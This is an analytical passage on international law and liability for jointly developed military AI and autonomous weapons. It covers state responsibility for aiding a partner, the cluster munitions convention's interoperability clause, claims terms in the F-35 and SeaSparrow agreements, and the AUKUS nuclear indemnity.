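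Australia has taken a leading part in work on how to review autonomous weapons. The Australian Defence Force held an expert meeting in Sydney in March 2023, where officials, academics and people from industry refined a list of 30 elements of possible good practice, according to the Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices*. A second meeting followed in Sydney in 2024, and in March 2025 the Australian government convened a third in Geneva, where officials from several countries described how they conduct their reviews. The institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* anticipates a fuller guide to good practice by specialists.

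All of this is voluntary, and the meetings covered how states review weapons, not joint reviews. Australia's 2026 military AI policy commits to Article 36 reviews, but The Conversation's *Australia's new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (2026) described it as reading "more like a statement of intent". Mako, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, proposes going beyond the legal minimum with an independent mechanism inside the Australian forces, which would use a written doctrine on human control to assess high-risk systems before they enter service.

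### When a partner misuses a shared model

A state is responsible for what its own forces do. If an American crew carries out an unlawful drone attack, the United States is responsible, even if British engineers trained the model that chose the target. Britain might share the responsibility because it helped.

The rule on helping is Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but in 2007 the International Court of Justice treated Article 16 as customary law in the genocide case that Bosnia brought against Serbia. A state is responsible for aid or assistance if all of these conditions hold:

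- Another state commits an internationally wrongful act.
- The aid contributes significantly to that act.
- The helper gives the aid knowing the circumstances of the act.
- The act would also be wrongful if the helper had committed it.

The commission's commentary adds that the helper must intend to facilitate the act. Lawyers disagree on whether the helper must want the unlawful result or only be practically certain that it will follow.

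Knowledge is usually the hardest condition to prove. According to the commentary, a state that supplies material help does not normally take on the risk that the recipient will misuse it. Knowing that a model sometimes makes mistakes is also not enough, since all models do.

Suppose Britain gives an ally a classifier in January, after testing it on warships and cargo vessels. In March the ally's drones sink two fishing boats. In April Britain receives the logs, which show that the ally is using the drones among fishing fleets without further checks on targets. In June Britain sends an updated model, and the sinkings continue.

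Britain is probably not responsible for the March sinkings, because it did not know how the ally would use the classifier. The sinkings may also have been lawful. The law of war forbids deliberate and indiscriminate attacks on civilians and requires attackers to take feasible precautions, but an honest mistake made after taking those precautions is not a violation.

Britain's position is worse by June, because it knows how the ally is using the drones and its update helps to keep them in service. Britain could answer that it sent the update to reduce mistakes. That would be a good argument if the new model had learned to recognise fishing boats, but not if it only worked faster.

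A country that sells a missile may have little to do with it afterwards, but a country that keeps retraining an ally's model gives new help with each version and knows more each time. A cautious legal adviser might therefore prefer not to receive a partner's logs, even though partners need each other's logs to test a shared model properly. Refusing to look at obvious evidence would be a weak defence, because many lawyers treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Mako also warns that the effects of an autonomous system can be difficult to trace, which makes it harder to establish whether an action was deliberate, accidental or a system error. A partner without the logs would find this even more difficult.

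### The cluster munitions precedent

Article 16 is little use when different treaties bind the partners, because it applies only if the act is wrongful for the state that commits it. For example, Britain and Australia have joined the 2008 convention that bans cluster munitions, which scatter smaller bombs over an area, but the United States has not. If American aircraft dropped them on a military target in an otherwise lawful attack, the United States would have broken no rule that binds it, so Britain could not be responsible under Article 16 for helping.

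Britain would still have duties under the convention, which forbids its parties to assist anyone with a banned activity. Article 21 was a compromise that let them keep working with allies outside the treaty. No similar treaty exists for autonomous weapons, but the table shows how the same rules might work if Australia had joined one and the United States had not.

| Article 21 of the cluster munitions convention | The same rule for automatic attacks by drones |
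|---|---|
| A party may take part in military operations with a non-party that might use the weapon | Australian ships could sail with American drones that attack automatically |
| A party must tell non-parties about its obligations and make its best efforts to discourage use | Australian officers would have to argue against automatic mode when planning the operation |
| A party may not itself develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use the weapon | Australian engineers could not help to build automatic mode |
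| A party may not expressly request the weapon where the choice of munitions is exclusively its own | An Australian commander who had sole choice of the mode could not ask for the automatic one |

Article 21 gives allies more freedom to fight together than to build weapons together. That would cause trouble for a joint programme in which allies used the same software and each government locked the modes it rejected. Locking a banned mode might keep Australia's crews within the treaty, but its engineers would still have helped to develop software containing that mode. It is less clear whether contributing sonar recordings to the common training set would count as developing the weapon or assisting with it.

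Parties to the cluster munitions convention disagree about how far Article 21 loosens the ban on assistance. Campaigners argue that it protects soldiers who serve beside a non-party's forces but does not permit deliberate help. Australia's law gives its personnel a fairly broad defence for what they do in joint operations. The ban has not stopped allies from cooperating. When the United States decided to send cluster munitions to Ukraine in July 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that Britain discouraged their use, but Britain continued to work closely with both countries.

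### Accidents during joint tests

Article 16 and the cluster munitions convention determine who broke the law, but not who pays for an accident in which nobody broke it. Partners usually agree on this in advance. The 2014 agreement on joint F-35 testing, in the Department of State's treaty series, has typical terms.

Each of the four countries gives up its claims against the others if their personnel, on official duty in the tests, injure its people or damage its property. If outsiders are harmed, the partners choose the most suitable country to handle the claim, and all of them share the cost in proportion to their contributions to the budget. On a $10 million claim, the United States would pay about $8.2 million, Britain $0.8 million, the Netherlands $0.7 million and Australia $0.3 million. A country whose personnel caused the harm recklessly, wilfully or through gross negligence pays the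 full cost.

Under these terms, the partners share risk rather than transfer it, and the smaller partners are well protected. But the terms apply only to test activities, so they don't cover an F-35 that fails on a combat mission. They also concern harm that government personnel cause, and the waiver doesn't cover injuries to contractors. Companies write much of the software in a modern weapon, and the terms of their contracts govern claims under those contracts.

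Under an annex on safety, each country investigates accidents involving its own aircraft, equipment or people, and if several countries are involved, they agree on who leads. Any other country involved may send a non-voting observer and read the report, except for information that national law protects. So if an AI model that one partner had trained caused another's aircraft to crash, the aircraft's owner would probably lead the investigation, but the evidence it most needed might be in the other country's files.

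The Evolved SeaSparrow Block 2, a missile that defends ships, is a closer parallel to joint AI because the partners were designing the weapon as well as testing it. Seven of the twelve countries that signed the agreement, including Australia and the United States, shared the costs. The U.S. Department of State's *Evolved SeaSparrow Missile Block 2* (2014) contains almost the same waiver as the F-35 agreement. Any older agreement between the partners takes precedence. Otherwise, the seven share the cost of outsiders' claims in the same ratio as the budget, and the other five pay nothing.

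The exception for gross negligence is weaker than the one in the F-35 agreement. It applies only if the participants "mutually determine" that somebody was grossly negligent, reckless or wilful, so the country responsible apparently has to agree that it was at fault. Under both agreements, the partners can only consult one another about a dispute and may not take it to any court or tribunal.

American disclosure policy also prevents the other countries from seeing design details of parts of the missile's guidance section, including some of its software. Suppose a test missile strays because of a fault in that software and hits a fishing boat, and the partners accept that government personnel caused the accident. All seven would share the cost, but only the United States could examine the software closely enough to judge whether its people had been grossly negligent.

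That comes close to a transfer of risk. The other countries knew about the restriction when they signed, and they were getting a better missile than most of them could have developed alone. Still, a partner that agrees to share the cost of another's mistakes has good reason to ask for access to the evidence about those mistakes.

### Australia's nuclear indemnity

The AUKUS submarine agreements are much less even-handed. The three countries signed an agreement on naval nuclear propulsion in August 2024, and it entered into force in January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AUKUS Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). The published text, the UK Government's *Cooperation related to Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (2024), requires Australia to indemnify Britain and the United States against "any liability, loss, costs, damage or injury" arising from nuclear risks, which are the dangers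 from the hazardous properties of the nuclear material, including radioactivity.

The indemnity covers risks connected with the design and manufacture of the reactors as well as their use, so Australia could have to pay for a mistake that American or British engineers made years before it received the submarine. There are two exceptions. Australia does not pay to the extent that somebody else has already paid, and it does not cover a submarine that has served in the US Navy until the Americans hand it over. There is no exception for gross negligence, which both of the older agreements treat separately. Britain and the United States also do not promise that the information or equipment they supply will be complete or suitable.

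In 2025 Britain and Australia signed a second treaty, at Geelong, on building a new class of submarine. Britain is leading the common design, to which Australia and the United States are also contributing, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Nuclear-Powered Submarine Partnership and Collaboration Agreement*. According to the UK Government's *Nuclear Powered Submarine Partnership Agreement* (2025), a government that receives equipment or services directly from the other waives its claims against that government over them, including claims about design, but may still pursue the companies involved. The waiver applies to both countries, so the one that receives more equipment and services gives up more claims.

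| Agreement | What it covers | Who pays for harm to outsiders | Exception for gross negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-35 tests, 2014 | Official test activities | All four, by budget share | Yes |
| SeaSparrow Block 2, 2014 | Development of the missile | The seven funding countries, by budget share | Yes, if the partners agree that it occurred |
| AUKUS nuclear propulsion, 2024 | Nuclear risks of transferred reactors and material | Australia, with two limited exceptions | No |
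| Geelong treaty, 2025 | Non-nuclear risks of direct transfers between governments | The receiving country cannot reclaim its costs from the supplying one | No |

Donald Rothwell, a professor of international law, told an Australian parliamentary committee that Australia was taking on all the risk of the nuclear-powered submarines, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Wording of the Agreement*. He also thought it unusual for such a complex treaty to lack a formal way to resolve disputes. The Australian Conservation Foundation wanted legal advice on how much the indemnity could cost.

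The Australian Submarine Agency replied that the indemnity was consistent with Australia's commitment to be a responsible owner of the technology. It told Breaking Defense (*AUKUS language contains exit clause for the US*, 2024) that such terms were "not uncommon", and that no British or American submarine reactor accident had harmed human health or the environment in 60 years. That record suggests the indemnity will probably never cost Australia much. It also means Britain and the United States could have kept the risk at little expected cost, so the record doesn't explain why Australia should bear it.

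The committee accepted the terms because the agreement is long-lasting and complex, and did not think they were unfairly weighted against Australia. The indemnity is an exchange that Australia knowingly chose. Its terms were public, Parliament examined them before the agreement took effect, and Australia gets submarines that it could not otherwise have. But the indemnity is also the clearest written case of one AUKUS partner taking on a cost that would otherwise fall on the others.

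### The gap in the AI agreements

No public agreement on jointly built military AI appears to contain a comparable indemnity, or even a claims clause like the one for the F-35 tests. The AUKUS governments have not published the text of their 2024 AI arrangement. The UK Government's *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* lists shared standards and common control systems among the project's aims. Nockels did not mention liability in the webinar that the Australian Department of Defence published. The British-Ukrainian declaration on AI is not legally binding, so it could not impose an indemnity.

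The AUKUS AI arrangement may be subject to liability terms even if it does not state any. Project arrangements are often made under a general memorandum, as the American test arrangements are, and could take their claims rules from it. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaties and Other International Acts Series 09-312*, a memorandum between the American and British defence ministries, has a section on liability and claims and a model for such project arrangements.

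If the partners used the F-35 terms for AI, they would have to decide what gross negligence means for a model that nobody programmed line by line. For example, one navy might retrain the shared sonar classifier, run 50 trials instead of the usual 300, and send it to the others before an exercise. A partner that loses a vehicle as a result may call this reckless, while the sender may call it a normal wartime update. Without an agreed minimum of testing, the two would have no rule to settle the dispute.

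If they used the submarine terms instead, the navy that received the classifier would bear the loss however few trials its ally had run. It could reasonably ask for something in exchange, such as a waiver limited to weaknesses its ally had disclosed before delivery. The supplier would then have a financial reason to disclose known failures it might otherwise keep secret.
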